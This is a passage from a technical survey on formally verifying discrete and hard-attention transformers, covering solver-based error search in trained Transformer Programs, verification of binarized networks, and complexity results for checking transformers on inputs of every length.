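They also tracked how the network became more discrete during training by measuring, at each epoch, the soft model's loss, the extra loss after replacing every soft choice with argmax, and the share of gates whose leading option was already the final one. The soft loss fell first, and the extra loss fell slightly later, as the gates settled on their final options. This delay was clearest on the harder tasks. Stopping when the soft loss levels off can therefore produce a poor hard model, even if a few more epochs would have produced a good one.

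Slower annealing helped when the network had more components than it needed. On a task that simulates a spring, a network with four layers, four heads per layer and four small feed-forward networks per layer gave these results:

| Length of annealing | Training loss |
|---|---|
| 25 epochs | 0.00369 |
| 50 epochs | 0.00000235 |
| 100 epochs | 0.000000394 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition between redundant components takes time to resolve. The evidence comes from one task, and the loss is the soft model's, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on the hard model.

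On the simple tasks of adding the last two numbers, simulating the spring and computing the parity of two bits, training succeeded from all three random starting points at every tested size with enough heads and feed-forward components for the task. The distance bias probably makes the search easier than in the original Transformer Programs. To copy the previous token, a Discrete Transformer can learn one large bias for a distance of 1, whereas a Transformer Program has to learn a separate row of its predicate matrix for every position.

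Extraction is less exact than in the original design. For each head, Zhang and colleagues test whether it usually copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each feed-forward network, a search program finds a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. The resulting code is short, but it summarizes behavior on sample data. If a head attends one position back on nearly all samples, the code does so on every input. A solver could show that the head does the same throughout the input region by proving that the position one step back always has the highest score there.

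The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks after rounding to the nearest whole number. The exceptions were binary addition (99%), balanced parentheses (98%), binary division by 3 (67%) and the motion of a particle in a magnetic field (2%). The trained networks had much larger losses on these four tasks than on the other 20, so the failures probably began in training rather than extraction.

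High accuracy at one length also doesn't show that a program works at other lengths. The program for running totals adds the previous total to the number nine positions back. Zhang and colleagues trained it on inputs of ten numbers followed by their totals, so the next number to add was always nine positions back. With 20 numbers, it would be 19 positions back, and the program would add the wrong one.

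## What solvers found in trained hard-attention networks

Transformer Programs are networks that Friedman and colleagues designed for conversion into Python. The accuracy figures for these programs come from sampled test inputs, and most of the figures include credit for partly correct answers, so a program can score well without being correct. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 of these networks, scored complete answers as well as single tokens, and then searched for inputs on which the selected programs fail.

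### Scoring complete answers

The nine tasks were the seven from the original study and two forms of adding numbers of one or two digits. In the second form, a letter before each digit marks its position. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained 48 architectures from five random starting points and selected one of the 240 runs as the baseline. They then changed the training data or architecture for some tasks. The table shows the baseline, the final version and the result of checking the final version:

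| Task | Baseline: tokens correct (%) | Baseline: complete answers correct (%) | Final: complete answers correct (%) | Errors found in final version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | None with up to 7 values |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | None with up to 6 values |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Yes |
| One type of bracket | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Yes |
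| Two types of brackets | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | None with up to 7 values |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Yes |

The two measures differ most on addition. An answer has up to five scored positions, including filler after the digits, so a token accuracy of 75.12% means about one wrong position per answer. If the errors are spread evenly, nearly every answer is wrong.

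Some of the final scores are not directly comparable with the baselines. For frequency ranking and double histogram, the test inputs changed along with the training data. The 57.60% for frequency ranking is also the soft model's score. The baselines themselves come from favorable runs. Across five starting points, complete-answer accuracy on double histogram ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%, and three of the five addition runs produced no correct answers.

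### From a trained checkpoint to a solver query

Lee and colleagues searched for errors with TransformerProgramVerification, an open-source tool built on the SMT solver Z3. The tool rebuilds the hard model from the trained weights and translates its operations, including the final classifier, into logical constraints. Each query fixes the input length, the permitted symbols and a property the model should satisfy, and Z3 searches for an input that violates the property. In the histogram task, the model must output how often each position's value occurs in the input, so Z3 searches for a sequence where at least one output differs from the true count.

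The tool runs the extracted Python program on any sequence that Z3 finds. A wrong answer confirms the error, even if the constraints contain mistakes. If twenty sequences in a row are false alarms, or if Z3 times out or returns "unknown", the check is inconclusive.

An "unsatisfiable" answer proves the Python program correct at the chosen length only if the constraints describe the program faithfully and the property captures the whole task. Frequency ranking requires listing each distinct value once, from most to least frequent, with ties in order of first appearance, but the encoded property leaves out the rule for ties. For the input [5, 4, 5, 4, 1], the right answer is [5, 4, 1], although [4, 5, 1] would also satisfy the property. Any violation is still a real error, but finding none would not show that the program handles ties correctly.

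The solver can also have a bug. To guard against this, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, have their solver produce a proof that a separate, formally verified program checks. The solver solved all 125 robustness problems for which no violating input exists, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. While building the system, they found that the solver sometimes made invalid deductions because it failed to update its records after reversing the signs in a constraint. A proof checker catches such errors, but it does not check whether the original formula describes the right network.

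### A counting program that passed its sampled test

The baseline histogram program got every answer right on its sampled test, but the solver found that it fails on the input of seven 4s. It should output 7 at every position but outputs 6. The input uses only symbols and lengths that the task allowed during training.

The code shows that the error comes from the classifier. The program counts seven copies correctly, but the classifier can choose only among the labels in the training examples, which were 1 to 6. Only one in 46,656 sequences of seven values drawn from six symbols repeats the same value throughout, so a random sample can easily contain none.

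Lee and colleagues ran another network with the same architecture on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values and found 42 failures. It was wrong on all six sequences with seven copies of one value, and on 36 of the 216 sequences in which the most frequent value appears six times. The missing label cannot explain those 36 failures, because the label 6 was available. A uniformly random test of 2,000 sequences would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

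Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that 45% of the examples came from a generator that produced high counts. Most of these examples repeated a single value throughout, and the rest had one value in at least half of the positions. They retrained the whole network from five starting points, and all five hard models were correct on all 335,922 sequences.

One of the retrained programs is correct throughout the checked domain, but it does not simply convert a count of seven into the label 7. For seven copies of 4, the count at one position still favors the label 6. The program also adds up the counts at all seven positions, which gives 49, and the classifier's weight on this sum favors 7. The final scores are 67.80 for 7 and 54.41 for 6.

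### Sorting needed many attempts

The same approach did not work reliably for sorting. The baseline program was also perfect on its sampled test, but it turned six copies of 3 into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3], which changes one of the values instead of merely misplacing it. Lee and colleagues tried six new mixtures of training examples and ran the hard models on all 19,530 sequences of one to six values drawn from five symbols:

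| Training examples | Failures in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% high counts | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% high counts | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 45% high counts | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% modeled on remaining failures | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| Distinct random sequences plus 30% hard cases | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
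| Distinct random sequences plus 50% hard cases | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

When high-count sequences made up 45% of the training set, all five networks correctly sorted six identical values but made more mistakes elsewhere, probably because repeated examples of difficult sequences displaced other sequences. Keeping a base of distinct random sequences reduced these mistakes, and one of the five runs with 30% hard cases made no errors.

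That was the only success in about 30 retraining runs. Picking the best of many runs can inflate a score on a sampled test, but this check covered every input, so the selection does not weaken the result for the chosen model. The training method is still unreliable, even though checking can identify a correct network when training produces one.

### Reading the remaining errors

Correct intermediate results can still lead to a wrong answer. For frequency ranking, the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] should give [4, 3, 1], but the baseline program returned [4, 4, 1]. At the second position, it correctly counted four copies of 4. Without this count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4 (15.894 against 15.797). The classifier's weights on the count subtracted 8.584 from the score for 3 but only 1.445 from the score for 4, so the program repeated the 4.

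Lee and colleagues then trained a larger network on more data with more ties, and the new program returned [4, 1, 1] for the same input. It counted the 3s correctly, but the weights on the count again favored the wrong answer. Both programs have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned attention heads and feed-forward layers. The traces explain individual mistakes, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the full ranking method from either program.

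For addition, a new mixture of operand lengths raised the share of complete answers from 2.73% to 58.48% without hints, and from 39.66% to 65.20% with them. In the new mixture, 55% of the examples added two two-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues also requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000, so the mixture may not account for the whole gain. Further changes produced the final scores in the first table, but the programs still made errors, such as 19 + 22 = 31 without hints and 9 + 99 = 107 with them.

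Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs by hand to test whether the architecture could represent correct solutions. Their addition program needs two more layers than the number of digits in each operand, so two-digit addition takes four layers, the same depth as the trained networks. Their bracket programs use six layers, but training six-layer networks barely helped, and the networks still failed to learn a correct solution. The best of five runs scored 97.55% on one type of bracket, compared with 98.60% for the four-layer baseline, and 96.50% on two types, compared with 95.75%.

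### Accuracy lost while hardening

Some networks were nearly perfect while soft and became less accurate as their choices hardened. The addition network scored 90.50% as a soft model at epoch 71 of 500, while its extracted program scored 14.16%. If the usual schedule covered the whole run, the temperature was still about 1.3 at that epoch. An option that leads its rival by 1 gets only about twice the weight at that temperature, so the soft model could depend on mixtures that the extracted program cannot form.

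By the end of training, the same run scored 56.12%. Annealing gave the network time to adapt to harder attention and avoided much of the accuracy loss from converting it at epoch 71, but the final score was still 34 points below the run's peak with soft attention. The run with the best final score, 69.60%, did not have the highest soft-attention peak.

On the double histogram, all five runs peaked above 99.89% soft accuracy, but their final scores were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. Soft accuracy was therefore almost useless for predicting which runs would fail. Keeping only the run with the highest soft peak could easily discard the one correct program, so it makes sense to harden and check every run.

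Lee and colleagues also tried a cyclic recipe on frequency ranking, where the adaptive recipe had already done worse than the standard one. The cyclic recipe lowered the temperature in three cycles, starting from 2 instead of 3. It averaged 55.38% of tokens correct, compared with 81.78% for the standard recipe. The worst standard run scored 80.90%, higher than any of the ten adaptive and cyclic runs. Lee and colleagues did not separate the effect of the cyclic schedule from that of the data, so this result does not show that raising the temperature again is itself harmful.

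For addition, training for 500 epochs with a penalty on undecided choices raised average token accuracy from 91.61% to 93.03%. Accuracy rose in the two weakest runs and fell in the strongest. This training also used more data, so the penalty may not have caused the improvement.

### When a solver beats enumeration

The long Z3 runs described earlier were on the double histogram. Z3 took 5,923 seconds to rule out errors at a total length of seven (six values and a start symbol), where there are only 46,656 possible inputs. Running the program on all of them would be faster if it handled more than eight inputs per second. At length eight, Z3 had not finished after eight hours, but running the program on all 279,936 inputs revealed no errors.

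Z3 was slow for inputs this short, but these times don't show that it scales worse than enumeration. Adding one value multiplies the number of inputs by six, while Z3's time had grown by a factor of at least 4.9 when Lee and colleagues stopped it. The training data also included sequences of eight values, which neither method covered. With six symbols, there are 1,679,616 such sequences, which is few enough to enumerate.

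Enumeration becomes less attractive when the bracket task has two types of bracket instead of one, because the number of possible 15-bracket sequences rises from 32,768 to about 1.07 billion. With two types, a solver would save work if it could reject many sequences at once. On the six-layer program, however, the solver reached its time limit, and an ordinary test found an error.

A solver has a clear advantage over enumeration when the input region contains infinitely many points, or when fixing a few choices settles the answer for a huge number of inputs. Neither condition held for the double histogram, where every input was a short string and the program combined information from 16 heads per layer. Enumeration is also easier to trust on small discrete domains because it runs the program directly, without translating it into constraints.

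### A checked circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

Somani combined listed inputs with a continuous robustness check. The model had to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani first looked for a small circuit, a subset of the trained model's connections that gives the right answer when all other connections contribute zero. In the last of several attempts, a circuit with 17 connections gave the wrong answer on one of 512 new prompts. On a similar bracket task, the only circuit without errors on the new prompts used all 144 attention heads.

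To construct a circuit, Somani then searched for program heads, the fixed attention rules described earlier, and found ones that could replace two learned attention heads. Training adjusted only the replacements' value and output matrices. One of the two replacements was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the input embedding to the first feed-forward layer, from that layer to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output scores.

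The verification covered 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark. Each prompt fixes what the rule-based head reads and which linear piece each unit uses, so the circuit's two output scores can be computed as exact fractions without a search. Checking all the prompts took 66.61 seconds. An earlier encoding that kept the intermediate variables took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt. At that rate, all 1,280 would take about a week.

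The circuit chose the correct mark for every prompt. Enumeration would be enough to establish that, but the check also covered every small change to the vector just before the output scores. Let m be the correct mark's lead over the other mark, and let u and w be the weight vectors that produce their scores. If each coordinate of the final vector changes by at most ε, the lead falls by at most

ε(|u₁ − w₁| + |u₂ − w₂| + …)

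The answer cannot change if m is greater than this amount. For example, with a lead of 3 and absolute differences that add up to 150, the answer is safe for any ε below 0.02. Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest safe limit was 0.01515. These changes affect a vector inside the network, so the result does not cover changes to the wording of a prompt.

The proof also does not explain how the full model closes quotations. Without the two rule-based heads, the full model still made the correct choice on 1,256 prompts, because other parts could do the task. Somani found that the original model already had this ability before the rules were installed. The solver also found that the circuit fails on a short artificial input outside the 1,280 prompts.

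Unlike a Transformer Program, this method retained a general language model. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 24.67 to 25.57. But Somani's exact result covers one narrow decision in one constructed circuit, whereas the checks on the histogram networks covered every output of the whole network on the chosen domain.

### Binarized networks as a precedent

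Training with straight-through gradients and then verifying exactly is more mature for binarized networks. Their neurons output 0 or 1, and their weights are −1 or 1, with 0 also allowed in sparse versions. A neuron turns on when enough of its inputs have the required values, and a Boolean solver can represent this condition without real arithmetic. The forward pass uses these discrete values throughout training, so there is no later hardening step that could reduce accuracy.

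Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that handles such counting constraints directly. They compared their larger image classifiers with published results for real-valued networks of the same architecture:

| Images and maximum pixel change | Accuracy, binarized / real-valued (%) | Verified accuracy, binarized / real-valued (%) | Time per image, binarized / real-valued (s) |
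|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.46 / 98.95 | 91.68 / 95.6 | 0.11 / 157 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 96.36 / 97.54 | 77.59 / 59.6 | 0.12 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35 / 61.41 | 30.49 / 41.4 | 0.18 / 366 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00 / 42.81 | 22.55 / 19.8 | 0.18 / 422 |

Verified accuracy is the share of images for which the solver proves the network gives the correct class despite any permitted change. The binarized networks were less accurate on ordinary images, especially on CIFAR-10, but the solver finished on every image. Timeouts lowered verified accuracy for the real-valued networks, most notably on digits with changes of up to 0.3, where 24.1% of cases timed out.

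Exact checking also showed that gradient-based attacks can overestimate robustness. In one of Jia and Rinard's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network kept 22.79% accuracy under attack, but the solver verified only 11.13%. The attack used an approximate gradient for the rounding step and missed about half of the images that a permitted change could still make the network misclassify. An attack that uses straight-through gradients on an argmax network could fail for the same reason.

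The choice of solver and formulation still matters. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, used big-M constraints to verify binarized digit classifiers and found that the constraints' loose relaxations made the problem hard. On the largest network, the basic formulation took 1,184 seconds on average. Fixing neurons whose outputs could not change within the input region reduced this to 276 seconds, and adding constraints on pairs of neurons reduced it to 68. Removing attention keys that cannot have the highest score should help for the same reason as fixing neurons.

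Jia and Rinard also made the networks themselves easier to verify by penalizing high thresholds during training, so that fewer active inputs are needed to determine a neuron's output. On a large digit classifier, this cut the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds but lowered accuracy from 98.88% to 96.26%. For hard attention, a similar penalty could encourage larger score gaps, which would let a verifier exclude more keys before the search.

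## Verifying for inputs of every length

The encodings described so far create variables for every position, so each covers only one input length. Proving a property for every length up to seven does not establish what the network does at length eight.

Some networks accept inputs only up to a fixed length, so checking every permitted length covers everything they can do. A Transformer Program is one example, because it stores position as a variable with a fixed number of values. But a network with no position encodings, or with a formula that gives an encoding for every position, accepts strings of any length, so the verifier has infinitely many lengths to cover.

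Researchers usually study a simple version of the problem, which is whether a network that accepts or rejects strings accepts at least one. Many properties reduce to this question. To show that a network accepts only strings with a required keyword, for example, a verifier can check whether it accepts any string without the keyword.

### The problem at a fixed length

A counterexample is easy to check if the scores are linear and the region and property are given by linear inequalities. Once the position that each query selects and the state of each ReLU are fixed, only a linear program remains. If the tie-breaking rule requires strict inequalities, the program maximizes the smallest margin by which they hold, and this maximum must be positive.

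For the network with 2 layers of 4 heads and 16 tokens, the list needs 512 bits for the attention choices (128 choices of 4 bits each) and one bit per ReLU. Because the list is short and the check is fast, the search for a counterexample is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Bollig shows that ReLUs alone make the search NP-complete, so adding hard attention with linear scores does not put it in a harder class. This argument does not cover continuous inputs with query-key products, because quadratic constraints remain after the choices are fixed.

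For strings over a finite alphabet, the string itself is enough, because the verifier can run the network on it. Finding the string can still be hard. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied how hard it is to certify that a language model leaks a secret on none of the prompts in a given set. The attention layers in their models compute exact weighted averages. If the early layers attend only to short windows and a single final head attends to the whole prompt, certification takes polynomial time. That head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums over tokens. Multiplying by the denominator leaves a single sum, which an algorithm can optimize step by step along the prompt. Finding a leaking prompt is NP-complete if two layers attend to the whole prompt, even with one head each.

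### Translating between attention heads and temporal logic

A verifier can cover every length at once by describing the network with a formula in linear temporal logic, which applies to strings of any length. The logic includes the operator *since*. The formula "φ since ψ" is true at the current position if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that this logic has the same expressive power as hard-attention transformers with strict masks and no position encodings. A strict mask lets each position attend only to earlier positions, or only to later ones, and never to itself. The logic and these transformers both define exactly the star-free languages, the sets of strings that can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation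 and complement. For example, the set of strings that repeat "ab" is star-free because it contains exactly the strings that do not start with b, end with a, or contain "aa" or "bb", but the set of strings made of an even number of a's is not star-free.

For example, the formula "# and (b since #)" describes strings that end with a #, any number of b's and another #. One attention head can compute the part in parentheses:

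- The query is 1 at every position.
- The key is 0 for b and 1 for any other symbol.
- The value is 1 for # and 0 for any other symbol.
- The head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the right.

The head finds the most recent symbol other than b and outputs 1 if that symbol is #. If all earlier symbols are b, every key ties at 0 and the head copies a 0 from the previous position, which is also correct. A unit completes the formula by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is the head's output and y is 1 if the current symbol is #.

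On the string #ab#, the keys and values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | # | a | b | # |
| Key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At position 4, the head can attend to positions 1 to 3. Positions 1 and 2 tie, and the rightmost rule selects position 2, so the head outputs 0. This is correct because an `a` is between the two `#` symbols.

The translation from network to logic works because hard attention copies vectors without mixing them. If m different vectors can occur before a layer with one head, each position combines its own vector with one of m copied vectors, or with nothing if the mask hides every position. So at most m(m + 1) different vectors can occur after the layer, however long the string is. Six symbols give at most 42 vectors after one layer and 1,806 after two. Each possible selection has a formula that holds only if no higher-scoring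 vector occurred earlier and no other vector with the same score has occurred since the copied one.

Position encodings extend what these networks can express. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, translated temporal logic with arbitrary conditions on position and string length into hard-attention networks. If an encoding marks the middle of the string, for example, a network can recognize a block of a's followed by equally many b's. Even with position encodings, no network that copies from one position per head can decide in general whether a string contains more a's than b's, although networks with average-hard attention can.

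### Why the side of the tie matters

With the leftmost rule, the head in the example would select position 1 of #ab# and wrongly output 1. Adding layers does not help. Jerad and colleagues prove that leftmost heads restricted to earlier positions can express only the operator "φ held at some earlier position", which cannot define "b since #".

Rightmost heads can simulate leftmost ones in two steps. One head marks every position that has an earlier match. The leftmost match is then the only unmarked match, so another head can select it without a tie. If the mask allows attention only to later positions, leftmost is the stronger rule instead, because it selects the nearest match.

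Soft attention at fixed precision has the same limit as leftmost-hard attention. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this limit is why transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, where a model must recall the symbol that followed the most recent "write" instruction. The task is star-free, so this difficulty is also evidence against a prediction that *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) draws from the theory of hard attention, that transformers find a task easy exactly when its language is star-free. Attention restricted to recent tokens makes up for part of the limit. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that it adds operators for looking back a bounded number of steps.

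### Small networks with enormous counters

Temporal logic gives an exact way to verify a transformer on inputs of every length, but it can be extremely slow. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether a hard-attention transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the network.

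The proof starts with a network that checks a counter. With four bits, it accepts only strings that list the numbers from 0 to 15 in binary, each followed by a letter that carries data:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

At each #, a rightmost head finds the previous #, and ReLU units check that the new number is larger by one. The network's size grows only polynomially with the number of bits N, but the shortest accepted string must list all 2^N numbers. That string has 96 symbols for 4 bits and about 23 million for 20 bits.

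Repeating the count turns the string into a grid. Each run through the counter is a row of 2^N cells, and the number in front of each cell gives its column. To find the cell above, a head can use the column number's N bits, written as −1 or 1, as both query and key. The score is N only if all the bits match, so every earlier cell in the same column ties for the highest score. The rightmost rule selects the one in the previous row.

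The network can now check a computation by comparing each cell with its neighbors to the left and above. Each row holds the memory of a simple computer at one moment, and local rules determine whether a row follows from the one before. The proof states these rules as tiles whose edges must match. The network accepts a string only if the string records a complete computation that ends successfully. Deciding whether the network accepts at least one string therefore means deciding whether a computation with 2^N memory cells can succeed, which is EXPSPACE-complete.

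Those 2^N cells can hold a binary counter that runs through 2^(2^N) values. With N = 10, a successful computation needs about 10^308 rows, so the shortest string accepted by a small network can be too long to write down.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that exponential memory is enough to solve the problem. Every number in such a network needs only polynomially many digits, so the equivalent temporal formula is at most exponentially longer than the network, and testing a temporal formula takes memory polynomial in its length. The translation also implies that the shortest accepted string has at most doubly exponential length. In principle, checking every string up to that length would settle the question for all lengths, but the counter shows that a much lower limit would fail for some networks.

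The leftmost rule makes the problem easier. With this rule and a mask that hides later positions, the problem is in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

These results concern the worst case, and the hard networks are constructed by hand. Training may never produce a large counter, since it failed on Friedman and colleagues' 16-token reversal task, which needs only two attention heads that work together. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions, and they propose looking for classes of networks that cannot hold large counters. Solvers can verify some large ReLU networks even though the problem is NP-complete. It is not known whether trained hard-attention networks have structure that would similarly help with verification at every length.

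### When attention averages

If attention averages with unlimited precision, there may be no algorithm that can verify a transformer for inputs of every length. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an average-hard or softmax transformer accepts at least one string. This holds even for transformers with two attention layers and no masks or position encodings.

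The reason is that repeated averaging can multiply counts. Suppose x of the n symbols in a string are a's. If all scores are equal, a head that averages a 1 for each a and a 0 for every other symbol outputs x/n. ReLU units can keep this number at the positions with an a and replace it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again then gives (x/n)². In a similar way, a network can test equations such as

x² = 61y² + 1

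where x and y are the numbers of a's and b's. (An end marker, which occurs exactly once, supplies the constant 1.) The shortest solution with at least one b has 1,766,319,049 a's and 226,153,980 b's. For polynomial equations in general, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether a whole-number solution exists. An algorithm for these transformers would have to solve that problem too.

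With fixed precision, x/n rounds to one of finitely many numbers, so the construction fails on long strings. *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that verification is then decidable for transformers with softmax or average-hard attention, provided that their position encodings are periodic. The problem becomes undecidable for average-hard transformers with sufficiently expressive position encodings if precision grows even logarithmically with input length.

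| Attention | Precision | Masks and positions | Does the network accept any string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightmost-hard | Fixed or exact fractions | Earlier positions only, no position encodings | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Leftmost-hard | Fixed or exact fractions | Earlier positions only, no position encodings | In NEXP |
| Average-hard or softmax | Fixed | Periodic position encodings | In NEXP |
| Average-hard or softmax | Unbounded | No masks or position encodings | Undecidable |

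Real networks run at fixed precision, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply to them. However, a method that takes exponential time is still impractical for a large network.

### Checking counting programs in practice

Jiang and colleagues built a practical tool for the counting language C-RASP. In C-RASP, #φ is the number of positions up to the current one where φ holds. A program that checks for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets and records a violation wherever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts if there are no violations and the final counts are equal.

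C-RASP suits softmax transformers because a head that scores every position equally computes the share of positions that meet a condition. Unlike hard attention, C-RASP can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, but it cannot express the flip-flop task, which rightmost-hard attention can. In the experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers reliably handled strings longer than those they had trained on when the language was in C-RASP, and failed when it was not.

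No tool can verify every C-RASP program, because it is undecidable whether a program accepts at least one string. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute, from the size of two programs, an input length up to which checking that they agree is enough to prove them equivalent. For a restricted version of C-RASP, which matches the logic of leftmost-hard attention, the paper does give such a length, but it is exponential.

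Jiang and colleagues translate each program into Lustre, a language for control software that processes endless streams of data. A count becomes a variable that increases by 1 at each step where the condition holds. A model checker called Kind 2 then tries to prove that a property holds at every step.

Such a tool can cover all lengths by induction, proving that a property holds at the first step and that each step preserves it. In the bracket program, for example, the property "if there have been no violations, the closing brackets do not outnumber the opening ones" is true at every step. But the inductive step fails for this property alone, because it allows a violation count of −1, which a new violation would raise to 0. Adding the fact that the count is never negative, which is easy to prove by induction, completes the proof.

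The tool combines this check with a search for programs. In one application, the user supplies a reference program and the tool looks for a smaller equivalent one. A local search proposes a program that fits a set of example strings. Kind 2 then either proves the proposed program equivalent to the reference or returns a string on which the two differ, and the tool adds that string to the examples. In the other application, the program must fit labeled examples and accept only strings that a partial specification allows.

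Jiang and colleagues tested both applications on 18 languages, with a limit of 300 seconds per language for search and verification together. The tool found a smaller equivalent program for 15 languages and a program that met the constraints for 11. Some of the results were:

| Language | Smaller program: search / verification (s) | Constrained learning: search / verification (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's and nothing else | 1.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 8.3 |
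| Balanced brackets | 27.7 / 41.7 | Not found |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 88.7 / 42.4 | Not found |
| Up to four alternating blocks of a's and b's | 79.1 / 59.8 | 279.4 / 18.3 |
| Twelve given symbols in order, with gaps allowed | Not found | Not found |

Verification took between 6 and 91 seconds when the tool succeeded. On balanced brackets, search from random examples alone reached 99.5% test accuracy, while the loop with Kind 2 found a program proved equivalent to the reference at every length, which testing cannot establish.

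Such a proof shows only equivalence to the reference, which may itself be wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe one language as the strings with at least one *a*, but the program they print for it checks for a *b*. If they used that program as the reference, Kind 2 proved equivalence to the wrong language.

The verified programs come from the local search, not from the weights of a trained transformer. For the language with up to four alternating blocks, the tool found a program that was provably equivalent to the reference at every length. A transformer that Jiang and colleagues trained on the same language was right on only 66.4% of strings with up to 50 symbols and 49.9% of strings with 101 to 150.
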